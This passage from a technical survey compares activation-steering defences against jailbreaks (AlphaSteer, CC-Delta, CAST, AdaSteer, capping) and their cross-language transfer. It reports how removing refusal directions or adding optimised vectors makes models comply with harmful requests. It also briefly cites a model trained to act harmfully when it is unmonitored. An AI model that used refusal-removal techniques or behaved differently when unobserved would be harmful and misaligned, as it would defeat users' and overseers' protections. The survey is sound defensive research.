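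Differences in the fitting data may explain much of the apparent contradiction between the two sets of results. Sheng and colleagues fitted AlphaSteer on plain harmful requests and 1,000 prompts from a large jailbreak collection. This broad mixture may contain tricks similar to those in the test, even if it contains none of the same attack families. Chen and colleagues deliberately kept their partial fits narrow. Together, the results suggest that AlphaSteer stops a new attack if the fitting data included something like it. A useful further test would be to include PAIR in the fitting data and leave out its close relative TAP, since the published runs always include both or neither.

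### Filtering a jailbreak vector through sparse features

If a steering vector picks up peculiarities of the known attacks it was fitted on, one remedy is to remove those peculiarities from the vector. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) try this in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* with a method called CC-Delta. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list has about 131,000 entries, called features. Each feature is meant to represent one fairly specific thing, whereas each number in an ordinary activation mixes many.

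CC-Delta pairs each plain harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak template. Assogba and colleagues compare the features only on the words of the request, ignoring the template around it. They discard features that change in more than 95% of pairs, because these probably reflect the format of the templates. Of the rest, they keep those that shift consistently in one direction according to a statistical test, and rank them by the size of the shift relative to its spread. While the model runs, the defence moves the top-ranked features by their average difference, multiplied by a steering strength, and converts the result back into an ordinary activation.

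Assogba and colleagues show that CC-Delta is equivalent to steering with a fixed direction. Converting features back to activations is linear apart from a constant, so once the developer has chosen the features and the strength, the procedure amounts to adding one precomputed vector to every activation. In their check, the two versions differed by less than one part in a million on average. CC-Delta is in effect a filtered version of the jailbreak vector that Ball and colleagues subtracted.

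Assogba and colleagues fitted CC-Delta on five template attacks, including AIM and two "developer mode" scripts. They held out seven others: one that presents the request as an entry in a JSON dataset, one that splits words into fragments, and five kinds of persuasion. They mainly compared CC-Delta with dense steering, which adds the unfiltered average difference between plain and jailbroken requests at the same layer. On the held-out attacks, CC-Delta gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness on all four models, with the largest gap on Llama-3.1-8B. On Gemma-2-9B, dense steering was ahead on the attacks used for fitting but behind on the held-out ones, as one would expect if the unfiltered vector contains more that is specific to the known attacks.

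The paper plots the held-out results as curves without listing the values, but it gives figures for PAIR, which was also not used in the fit. The table shows these as harmfulness scores from 0 to 100, with CC-Delta first in each cell and dense steering second. Each column is a utility budget, which is the most points out of 100 that any of three measures of usefulness (knowledge, following instructions and fluency) may fall.

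| Model | No defence | 10-point budget | 25-point budget | 50-point budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.0 | 70.4 / 75.6 | 32.5 / 51.6 | 7.1 / 6.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.6 | 74.8 / 78.2 | 65.9 / 77.6 | 22.8 / 60.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.7 | 68.0 / 81.7 | 33.3 / 81.7 | 11.2 / 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.7 | 63.6 / 78.9 | 37.1 / 72.5 | 10.6 / 37.7 |

CC-Delta beats dense steering in all but one comparison. PAIR is a hard test because it revises its prompts in response to the model's answers. At the 10-point budget, already a noticeable loss for users, PAIR's harmfulness score stays above 60 on every model. Cutting that score by more than half on three of the models requires a 25-point budget.

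The budgets also affect how well the figures measure protection against unseen attacks. For each budget, Assogba and colleagues tried many combinations of strength and number of features, and picked the one with the highest safety score that stayed within the limit. They appear to have chosen it using the same results they report. If so, the direction was fitted without PAIR but the other settings were tuned on it, and the table shows what a developer could achieve after retuning for PAIR. The procedure also favours CC-Delta, because it has two settings to search over while dense steering has one, and because both methods act at a layer that the team selected for CC-Delta.

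Simpler defences were competitive when users could not accept a large loss of usefulness. On the 12 template and rewriting attacks together, CC-Delta with a 10-point budget reduced the harmfulness score on Llama from 32.5 to 25.9. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly before the prompt reduced it to 22.7 and left the measures of usefulness intact. OpenAI's moderation service, used to filter incoming prompts, did better than CC-Delta at this budget on all four models, both on the 12 attacks and on PAIR. The comparison favours the filter somewhat, because Assogba and colleagues give it the undefended model's usefulness scores and so don't count any harmless requests it would have blocked. CC-Delta's advantage is that it can reduce harmfulness further if the developer accepts a larger loss of usefulness.

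Sparse features alone don't explain the improvement over dense steering. On Llama, the trade-off between safety and usefulness got worse when Assogba and colleagues compared whole prompts instead of just the words of the request, and also when they left out the statistical test. With both changes, the model became safe but nearly useless. Dense steering stopped improving safety at all when they restricted its comparison to the words of the request. The choice of direction evidently matters here. Joad and colleagues found that it mattered little among refusal directions, but a vector computed from jailbreaks also carries their style, and removing that style seems to improve transfer.

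The selected features fit the idea that jailbreaks suppress something. All of the top 25 on Llama were weaker when the request appeared inside a jailbreak, and 19 didn't activate there at all. Their meaning is much less clear. The first responds to text about freedom of speech and assembly, but others respond to musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java code.

### Fitting a defence without any attack examples

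If a defence fitted on known attacks learns features that don't carry over to new ones, a developer could leave those attacks out of the fitting data. Rank-one safety injection, a method from 2025, does this. It computes one direction from harmful and harmless instructions and writes it permanently into the model's weights, so it has no gate and can't adjust to the request. Chen and colleagues included it as a baseline, and it performed well. On Mistral, it reduced the score for PAIR from 62.9 to 10.6, compared with 35.7 for AlphaSteer fitted on three other attack families.

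Jailbreak Antidote, whose direction also comes from plain prompts, did less well when Sheng and colleagues tested it as a baseline. It blocked an average of 76.9% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, close to the 78.0% its developers reported for a different set of attacks, but only 47.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and 43.9% on Gemma-2-9B. The settings may be part of the problem. The Gemma model blocked 75% of GCG attacks with no defence and 1% with Jailbreak Antidote, and pushing a model towards refusal shouldn't make it so much easier to attack.

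Chen and colleagues' own defence replaces real attacks with simulated ones. They start from activations of plain harmful requests that the model refuses, and search for vectors that differ from one another and cause a large and consistent change in later layers when added at an early one. The search uses no jailbreaks or examples of harmful answers, but many of the vectors work as jailbreaks. Of 512 vectors, an average of 267 got Mistral to answer a given harmful request, compared with 185 for Qwen2.5-7B and 148 for Llama-3-8B.

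Each added vector must be large enough to stop the model refusing, but not so large that the output turns into nonsense. Chen and colleagues therefore increase the vector's size until its effect on later layers is clearly no longer proportional to that size, and stop well before the model breaks down.

They then train a small neural network that assigns each activation a single number, high for activations that lead to refusal and low for all others. The defence moves an activation in whatever direction raises this number fastest:

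h' = h + η∇f(h)

Here f is the network's output, ∇f(h) is its gradient at h (the direction of steepest increase), and η is the step size. The defence repeats this step 20 times for each request. The training procedure searches for simulated jailbreaks that the current network fails to correct, and updates the network to correct them. A heavy penalty keeps the gradient near zero for harmless activations.

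The table compares the three methods. In each cell, the first number is the mean StrongREJECT score over the six attack families and the second is the share of harmless but borderline questions the model refused.

| Model | No defence | Rank-one injection | AlphaSteer | Simulated jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.9 / 7.4% | 6.0 / 31.4% | 5.4 / 24.4% | 4.0 / 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.7 / 1.7% | 8.5 / 35.7% | 5.9 / 25.6% | 5.3 / 20.7% |
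| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3 / 4.6% | 7.8 / 31.8% | 4.5 / 25.5% | 4.5 / 23.3% |

The two methods scored about the same, although the simulated approach was at a greater disadvantage than it appears. AlphaSteer's Mistral scores are identical to those of the version fitted on all six families, so AlphaSteer had examples of every attack in the test, while the simulated approach had none.

Over-refusal rose sharply under all three methods. Chen and colleagues' figures for AlphaSteer are much worse than Sheng and colleagues' own, which showed almost no change on XSTest. Chen and colleagues took their borderline questions from a different test set, OR-Bench, and fitted AlphaSteer themselves, so the questions, the fit or both could explain the difference. Their own method had an advantage here because its training data included 500 borderline questions from OR-Bench. They also chose 20 steps after comparing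 step counts on the same benchmarks they report, so jailbreak results informed this setting even though the training data contained no jailbreaks.

The simulated approach no longer uses a fixed direction, since the gradient depends on the activation. It could still count as plug-and-play because it needs no refitting for a new attack, but its success isn't direct evidence that a single direction is enough. Similarly, *SafeSteer*, the defence for models that take images and text, keeps a set of directions fixed but builds a new steering vector from them for each input. It reports an average attack success rate of 5.9%.

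The improvement may not come mainly from the extra flexibility. On Mistral, Chen and colleagues also compared their network with simpler versions of the push. A one-step linear map like AlphaSteer's scored 7.8 on PAIR, the same linear form applied in repeated steps scored 6.7, and the full network scored 6.3. If they trained all three on simulated jailbreaks, as the purpose of the comparison implies, even the linear map did far better on PAIR than AlphaSteer did when fitted on three real attack families. Most of the improvement would then come from more varied fitting data, and only a little from letting the direction change. Sheng and colleagues' results also give little reason to prefer a network. When they replaced AlphaSteer's linear regression with a small network, the share of attacks blocked on Llama rose by only 1.5 percentage points, and the share of safe XSTest questions answered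 fell from 91.2% to 63.6%.

Chen and colleagues warn that simulated attacks may not reach the activations produced by ciphers or Base64, a standard way of encoding text, because the simulations start from plain requests in ordinary language and move away from them in straight lines. Their six test families include no attack of that kind. On Llama, AlphaSteer was also weakest against ciphers.

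## Whether one steering strength suits every request

AlphaSteer adjusts its steering to each request, yet its success against some attacks still depended on a small difference in strength. A plain fixed vector shifts the model's activations by the same amount for every request. Its developer needs one strength that is high enough to stop attacks and low enough to spare harmless requests, and such a strength may not exist.

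### An example with four requests

Suppose a model refuses any request that scores 3 or more along the refusal direction. The table shows the scores of four invented requests without steering and at two steering strengths.

| Request | No steering | Strength 1.5 | Strength 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 (answers) | 3.5 (refuses) | 4.5 (refuses) |
| Attack B | 0.5 (answers) | 2 (answers) | 3 (refuses) |
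| Ordinary harmless request | 1 (answers) | 2.5 (answers) | 3.5 (refuses) |
| Borderline harmless request | 1.8 (answers) | 3.3 (refuses) | 4.3 (refuses) |

A steering strength of 1.5 stops attack A but not attack B, and it makes the model refuse the borderline request. A strength of 2.5 stops both attacks, but the model refuses every request. No strength stops B and still lets the model answer the ordinary request, because stopping B takes at least 2.5 and the model answers that request only below 2.

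Adding the same strength a to every score s has the same effect as lowering the refusal threshold from 3 to 3 − a, because the model refuses when s + a ≥ 3. This can separate attacks from harmless requests only if every attack scores higher than every harmless request. Attack B scores lower than the ordinary request, so any fixed strength that makes the model refuse B also makes it refuse the ordinary request.

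Without B, any strength from 1 up to 1.2 would stop A and let both harmless requests through. A developer who tested only on A could report a perfect result at 1.1 and would see no sign of B in the data. Real models don't base refusal on a single number, but the argument holds to the extent that refusal depends on the score.

### Where real attacks and harmless requests lie

In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. (They are a different team from the one that separated harmfulness from refusal.) Like Sheng and colleagues, they computed a refusal direction from harmful requests the model refused and ones it answered. They then measured where seven types of attack lay along this direction, and how much steering each request needed before the model refused it.

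The attack types lay at different points. The further a request was from the refusing side, the stronger the steering it needed, and the relationship was almost linear. Some harmless requests also lay far from the refusing side, among the attacks. Cases like attack B therefore occur in these models.

When Sheng and colleagues applied the same steering strength to every request, it stopped almost every attack, but Llama answered hardly any of the safe but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest. It may have answered a larger share of ordinary requests.

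### How evenly requests respond to the same push

The example also assumes that a strength of 1 raises every score by exactly 1. That holds for the activation at the steered layer, but the effect on the answer can differ between requests. If steering has only half the assumed effect on A, A needs a strength of 2. If it has one and a half times the assumed effect on the borderline request, the model refuses that request from a strength of 0.8 upwards. No strength then works for both requests, whereas any between 1 and 1.2 did before.

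Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this variation early on in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, and 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a single trait, such as a preference for immediate rewards. For each dataset, they computed a difference-in-means vector between answers that show the trait and answers that don't. They added this vector at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the model's preference for the trait's answer rose with the multiplier.

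The slope varied widely within every dataset, and in several of them almost half the inputs moved in the wrong direction. Part of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the answer showing the trait was labelled A or B. This happened even though the fitting data contained both labels equally often.

Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Most vectors that had worked on the original prompts still worked, but less well on average. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. That condition is hard for a jailbreak defence to meet, because jailbreaks succeed by making the model behave differently.

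Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. They used Llama 2 7B again, with 36 of these datasets. About a third of all inputs moved in the wrong direction, with a range from 3% to 50% across datasets. Two properties of the activations predicted how reliable a vector would be:

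- **Agreement.** Steering worked better when the activation differences for individual pairs of answers pointed in much the same direction as their average, the steering vector. Differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but the similarity is only 0.32, so the average describes neither pair well.
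- **Separation.** Steering also worked better when the two groups of activations overlapped little along the line between their averages.

The exact direction mattered less. Braun and colleagues wrote the training prompts in seven ways. The resulting vectors performed about equally well, even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07. Joad and colleagues found something similar for refusal directions.

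Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, covers the same experiments at greater length. Braun attributes the failures to adding one constant vector, which is too simple an operation for a behaviour that the model doesn't represent along a straight line, and offers the two properties as a practical diagnostic.

A developer of a fixed-direction defence could measure both properties on plain harmful and harmless prompts, before any attack appears. Refusal would probably score well on both, since adding a refusal direction made all the models Arditi and colleagues tested refuse harmless instructions. However, neither Tan and colleagues nor Braun and colleagues tested refusal, and both used older models and multiple-choice answers. Even a perfect score would only show that plain requests respond consistently, and an attack can still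 score far lower along the direction than those requests do.

Some vectors optimised on a single input work on nearly every other input. The blog post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* summarises experiments in which researchers used gradient descent to find a vector that made a chosen response to one prompt more or less likely. They made 24 such vectors to suppress refusal in Gemma-2-2B. With the best one, the model complied with 96.9% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set, but only three of the 24 exceeded 70%. For Llama-3.1-8B, they made a single vector, which reached 93.1% after they set its strength by reading answers to a few validation prompts.

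These results conflict with the example less than they seem to. The vectors remove refusal from plain harmful requests, and an attacker who uses them this way doesn't need to preserve the model's behaviour on harmless ones. The attacker can therefore steer more strongly than most requests need, as long as the output stays coherent.

A second experiment in the same post is closer to the problem a defender faces. It used a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions in fictional scenarios whenever the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. Subtracting the best vector turned 83.4% of its harmful choices into benign ones and changed only 1.1% of the choices that were already benign. One direction at one strength was therefore highly selective, but the test covered only one model choosing between two answers. The figures are also for whichever of several vectors did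 best on the test data, so they are probably somewhat too favourable.

### Switching the steering on past a threshold

Conditional activation steering, or CAST, is the gated defence by Lee and colleagues. It adds a switch to the basic formula:

h' = h + g·a·v

Here v is the refusal vector, a is the strength, and g is 1 if the request passes a test and 0 if it doesn't. The test compares the activation h with a condition vector c, which represents harmful requests. In its basic form, the score is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between h and c, and g is 1 when the score is above a threshold θ. At some layers harmful requests score lower than harmless ones, so there g is 1 when the score is below θ.

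Lee and colleagues build the vector v by attaching typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers to 100 harmless instructions. They build the vector c from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories, each paired with a harmless instruction. Their method also allows several conditions at once, each with its own threshold, so an operator can choose which topics the model refuses.

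In one example, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters is asked to name two countries that use the euro. It declines when the refusal vector is always on but answers with the gate, although it wrongly names the European Union as the first country.

In the example with four requests, a gate needs a second score that measures harm. Suppose attack A scores 3 for harm, attack B 2.5, the borderline request 1 and the ordinary request 0. If the gate allows steering only for requests that score above 2, a steering strength of 2.5 stops both attacks and leaves both harmless requests unaffected. This works because the harm score ranks both attacks above both harmless requests, which the refusal score does not.

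Both vectors, their layers, the threshold and the strength stay fixed. A new attack C with a harm score of 1.5 would never open the gate. A new attack D with a harm score of 2.5 and a refusal score of 0 would open it, but the push would raise D's refusal score only to 2.5, and the model would still answer. A larger strength would make the model refuse D, and a developer can use one because most harmless requests never receive the push. But the model would then almost certainly refuse any harmless request that opened the gate by mistake. CAST therefore makes the strength easier to choose, but depends much more on the threshold.

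Researchers who use CAST often reset this threshold. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes CAST, uses its own validation set to reselect the gate's layer, its threshold (searched from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001) and whether the gate triggers above or below that threshold. This gives CAST a fair chance against the other methods, but it does not show how well a gate works with settings chosen on other data.

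### Computing the strength for each request

AdaSteer, the defence that Zhao, Guo and colleagues built on their measurements, replaces the fixed strength with a calculation:

h' = h + λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂

The first term pushes towards refusal and the second towards answering. Two straight-line formulas set the strengths:

λ₁ = w₁p₁ + b₁ and λ₂ = w₂p₂ + b₂

Here p₁ is the request's position along the refusal direction, and p₂ is its position along a harmfulness direction, which runs from harmful requests the model answered to harmless ones it answered.

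To find w₁ and b₁, the team tried different strengths on harmful requests that the model had answered, and recorded which strength made it refuse each one. They fitted a curve to the pairs of position and strength. For w₂ and b₂, they did the reverse with harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. They then adjusted the fitted values with a grid search on validation data.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues describe this as steering along two directions, but their formulas amount to steering along one. They set v₁ equal to the refusal direction d₁. For v₂, they take the part of the harmfulness direction d₂ that lies along d₁:

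v₂ = (d₁·d₂) d₁

The bracket is a single number, so v₂ is parallel to v₁ and the whole push is

(λ₁ + (d₁·d₂)λ₂) d₁

AdaSteer measures the activation along two directions but moves it along only one. AlphaSteer is similar in form, since it also uses a linear score to set how far the activation moves along a fixed direction. Both methods freeze the direction and the numbers that convert a measurement into a steering strength.

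The example shows why AdaSteer needs both readings. If the strength were simply 3 minus the refusal score, A would get a push of 1, B 2.5 and D 3, each exactly enough to make the model refuse. But the ordinary harmless request would get a push of 2, and the model would refuse that too. The second term has to cancel the push for requests that look harmless. AdaSteer can stop D, which got past the gate's fixed strength, but it may also cancel the push for C, which still looks fairly harmless.

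The table shows Zhao, Guo and colleagues' results for three steering methods. The first number in each cell is the share of attacks blocked, averaged over seven attack types. The second is the share of safe but dangerous-sounding questions the model answered.

| Model | No defence | Jailbreak Antidote | CAST | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6% / 94.4% | 76.6% / 91.5% | 63.4% / 95.0% | 91.9% / 97.9% |
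| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% / 95.0% | 69.6% / 92.2% | 42.0% / 95.6% | 91.7% / 91.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% / 86.3% | 41.6% / 83.4% | 34.1% / 82.0% | 85.9% / 92.8% |

(The paper gives an average of 38.1% for undefended Llama, but its seven individual results average 44.6%.)

AdaSteer blocked far more attacks than Jailbreak Antidote's fixed vector. It also made two models over-refuse less than they did without a defence, though over-refusal rose slightly on Qwen. AdaSteer's second term probably explains the reductions, since it can turn a mistaken refusal into an answer.

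CAST hardly improved on the undefended Qwen and Gemma models and blocked none of the cipher attacks on any model, while AdaSteer blocked 75% to 88% of them. These results would be expected if CAST's gate stayed closed for disguised requests. But the tested version of CAST may also have been poorly tuned. On Qwen, it lowered the share of GCG attacks blocked from 88% to 68%. On Llama, it noticeably lowered the quality of ordinary answers, which suggests that the gate opened for harmless requests.

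AdaSteer also had an advantage, because Zhao, Guo and colleagues used a small set of jailbreaks to adjust its directions and curves after fitting them on ordinary prompts. This set doesn't overlap with the test data, but it may include the same attack families, so the results are only partial evidence of how AdaSteer handles unseen attacks.

### Setting a floor instead of a strength

Another way to vary the push is to raise only those activations that have fallen too low. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) does this under the name activation capping. The axis is a direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from other characters it can play. If v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the floor, the description corresponds to

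h' = h + max(0, τ − h·v) v

Capping raises any activation below the floor to the floor and leaves the rest unchanged. The developers had each model answer questions both as the assistant and in other roles, and recorded where the responses lay on the axis. They set the floor at about the 25th percentile of these positions, which is close to the average for the assistant's own responses. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect.

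Capping the refusal score wouldn't solve the example. A floor at 3 would make the model refuse every request, while a floor at 1 would raise B only to the level of the ordinary harmless request, so the model would still answer B. Capping makes more sense on the assistant axis, where the aim is to return the model to its normal state, not to push it past a refusal threshold. J-Anchor avoids the problem by setting its refusal target only after it detects risk in the request.

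The floor is also a fixed setting, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated in English don't transfer to other languages.

### When less over-refusal means less protection

A developer whose model refuses too much can steer it towards answering. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five ways of doing this on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They designed each vector to make the model answer harmless requests that sound harmful while still refusing harmful ones. They chose the steering strength from five values, using a validation set that contained both kinds of request but no jailbreaks.

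By the usual checks, most of the vectors were successful. The models answered more of the harmless requests, general knowledge and mathematics scores mostly held up, and the share of plain harmful requests they handled safely changed by between −10 and +5 percentage points. Goyal and Daumé then put 25 jailbreak prompts in front of 100 harmful requests. Safety on these fell in every case:

| Model | Jailbroken requests handled safely before steering | Change, depending on the method |
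|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | −19 to −30 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | −5 to −18 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | −8 to −15 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | 60% | −10 to −16 points |

A fixed strength can also fail when steering is used to reduce refusals. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 3, and a harmless request scores 3.2, a plain harmful request 5, and a jailbroken harmful request 3.4. Subtracting 0.5 from every score makes the model answer the harmless request and still refuse the plain harmful one, but the jailbroken request drops to 2.9 and the model answers it too. A validation set of plain requests can't reveal this failure, because the only requests in it that score near the threshold are harmless.

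Goyal and Daumé's plots of activations support this explanation. On Qwen, harmful requests with a jailbreak in front lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. The plots show only the two directions in which the activations varied most, so they illustrate the explanation more than they prove it. Goyal and Daumé suggest using jailbreaks to tune the vector or its strength, but warn that the result may not generalise to new attacks.

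### Steering for other purposes can weaken refusal

Developers also steer models to change their personality, opinions or style. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects refusal. They added steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and tested the models on 100 harmful requests with and without two simple jailbreak templates.

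Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. On plain harmful requests, the changes were mostly below 15 points. The meaning of the trait predicted the effect poorly. Steering towards sycophancy made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful.

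The angle between the vector and the refusal direction was a much better predictor. In five of the six models, it explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on one of the two jailbreaks. Vectors that pointed partly against the refusal direction weakened the model's defences. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a drop in cosine similarity from 0 to −0.1 was associated with an extra 19 points of attack success per unit of steering strength. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no such relationship.

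The same overlap also affected how often models refused harmless requests. On the Qwen models, a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which pointed partly along the refusal direction, sharply increased these refusals, while the self-awareness vector, which pointed against that direction, reduced them.

The practical risk for a fixed-direction defence is that someone adds a second vector after the developer has chosen the strength. In the example, a strength of 1.1 is enough to stop attack A. If a vector for a friendlier tone happens to lower every refusal score by 0.5, A's score reaches only 2.6 and the model answers. The strength is now too low, even though the model's weights, the attack and the defence have not changed.

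Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that even steering in random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%, though the vectors were often longer than the activations themselves.

### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each steering vector that overlaps with the refusal direction, to stop the vector from weakening refusal. This reduced the vectors' effect on attack success by only 11% to 25%, averaged over each model's tests. Overlap with the refusal direction predicts which vectors are dangerous, but most of the damage happens along other directions or returns in later layers.

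Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore search for the part to remove instead of assuming that it is the refusal direction. Their correction is

v* = v − (r̂·v) r̂

where v is the steering vector and r̂ is a direction of length 1 that they find by gradient descent. The search tries to make the steered model at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as the unsteered one. It does so under two limits: the vector must keep its intended effect, and refusals of harmless requests must not increase. (Li and Kasneci also call their method CAST, but it has no gate and is unrelated to Lee and colleagues' defence.)

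r̂ was fitted on plain harmful requests and on requests inside three jailbreak templates, then tested on three attack families not used in the fit. The table shows the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, from the unsteered model to the model steered at a strength of 1. The first number is for the original vectors and the second is for the corrected ones.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
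|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +5.6 / −10.5 | +16.2 / −19.2 | +5.5 / +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +16.9 / +0.7 | +36.7 / +2.5 | +8.0 / +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +12.4 / +1.9 | +14.3 / +0.1 | +8.2 / +1.5 |

The correction removed most or all of the added risk in every case. Although Li and Kasneci fitted it at strengths of 0.25 or 0.5, in both directions, no attack on any model succeeded more than 5 points more often than without steering at strengths of up to 1.5. On XSTest, which measures over-refusal, corrected vectors raised the refusal rate by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. The steered models kept most or all of the intended change in behaviour.

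This is much better transfer than AlphaSteer achieved when Chen and colleagues fitted it on a few attack families, but the task is easier. The correction has to undo the damage from one known vector, which is the same for every request, whereas a defence has to undo effects that differ from one attack to the next. A corrected vector also leaves the model's original weaknesses largely in place. On Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded 24.5% of the time without steering and still 15.7% with the corrected vectors.

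The limit on over-refusal proved essential. When Li and Kasneci removed it for one vector on Llama, attack success fell by about another point, but refusals of harmless requests rose to 13 points above the unsteered model. With both limits removed, these refusals rose by 50 points. Li and Kasneci set the over-refusal limit to zero in advance, but chose the limit on how much the correction may weaken the vector's effect by looking at how far safety recovered. They also fit r̂ to a particular steering vector, so an operator who adds a new vector has to run the search again.

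## Whether a direction found in one language works in others

Researchers fitted and tested nearly all the defences described so far on English prompts. But people use language models in many other languages, and an attacker can easily use a translation service to translate a harmful request and the model's answer. A defence fitted in English is therefore only as strong as it is in the language where it works worst, among those in which the model still gives useful answers.

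Many models already refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in others. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent three models 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9% of them in English and 3.5% in German, but 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Yoruba, a West African language, is the only one of the 14 that is clearly low-resource, meaning that developers have little text or software to work with.

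### Removing a direction in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues built their dataset, PolyRefuse, by machine-translating English prompts. They followed Arditi and colleagues' method to compute a refusal direction for a language, using only harmful prompts that the model tended to refuse. They then removed this direction while the model answered requests in all 14 languages.

Removing the English direction greatly increased the share of harmful requests answered by models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. On the three models tested further, removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, raising that share to around 90% or more in almost every language. For example, Gemma-2-9B went from answering about 58% of the Yoruba requests to over 90%. Directions computed from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly, though somewhat better on Gemma, which refuses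 more Yoruba requests than the other two models.

According to Wang and colleagues, the refusal direction transfers because the directions for different languages are nearly parallel at the layer and token where they read them. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found similar transfer between English and Chinese in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. However, they tested only removing the direction, and only in the model's two main training languages.

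### Why removal says little about protection

Removing a direction sets every request's score along it to zero. If a model refuses any request that scores at least 2, and a harmful request scores 4 in English and 2.5 in Thai, removal takes both scores to 0 and the model answers both requests. The test shows that refusal depends on this direction in both languages, but not how far apart the original scores were. That difference matters for a defence that adds the same amount to both scores.

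The removal test is also least informative in the languages that most need protection, because removing the direction can only change the outcome for requests the model would otherwise refuse. Llama already answers 83% of the harmful Yoruba requests, so the test covers only the other 17%. A defence has to stop the 83%, and Llama may fail to refuse them for reasons unrelated to this direction.

Wang and colleagues also tested adding directions from English, German and Thai. Compliance dropped to near zero in most languages on all three models. Yoruba was again the exception. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B cut compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

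Like Ball and colleagues' transfer test, this one covered only harmful requests. The results therefore show that an English direction can cause refusal in many languages, but not that it can do so without also making the model refuse harmless requests.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Results from Yoruba alone can't show whether other low-resource languages behave the same way. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian). Ivanova machine-translated the prompts and checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, so the Bashkir translations are the least certain. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered.

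| Language | No steering | English direction added | English direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 99.8% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 97.7% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 99.1% |

Adding the direction stopped 96% of the Belarusian requests that the model would otherwise have answered, but only about 53% of the Bashkir and Tajik ones. An attacker using Tajik would still succeed more than 40% of the time. Adding the direction more strongly might have stopped more requests, but Ivanova reports no test on harmless requests, so its effect on them is unknown.

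She also removed directions computed from the other languages, and here the high starting rates create a problem. After the removal of the Tajik direction, the model answered 92% of harmful Tajik requests, which looks like successful transfer until one notices that it answered 92% before. Ivanova therefore measures how much of the remaining room each removal used up:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

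A Δ of 1 means that the model now answers everything it used to refuse, and 0 means no change. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 97.7%, a gain of 9.8 of the 12.1 points available, so Δ is 0.81. The next table gives Δ for all 16 pairs, calculated from her compliance rates.

| Direction taken from | Tested in English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
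| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

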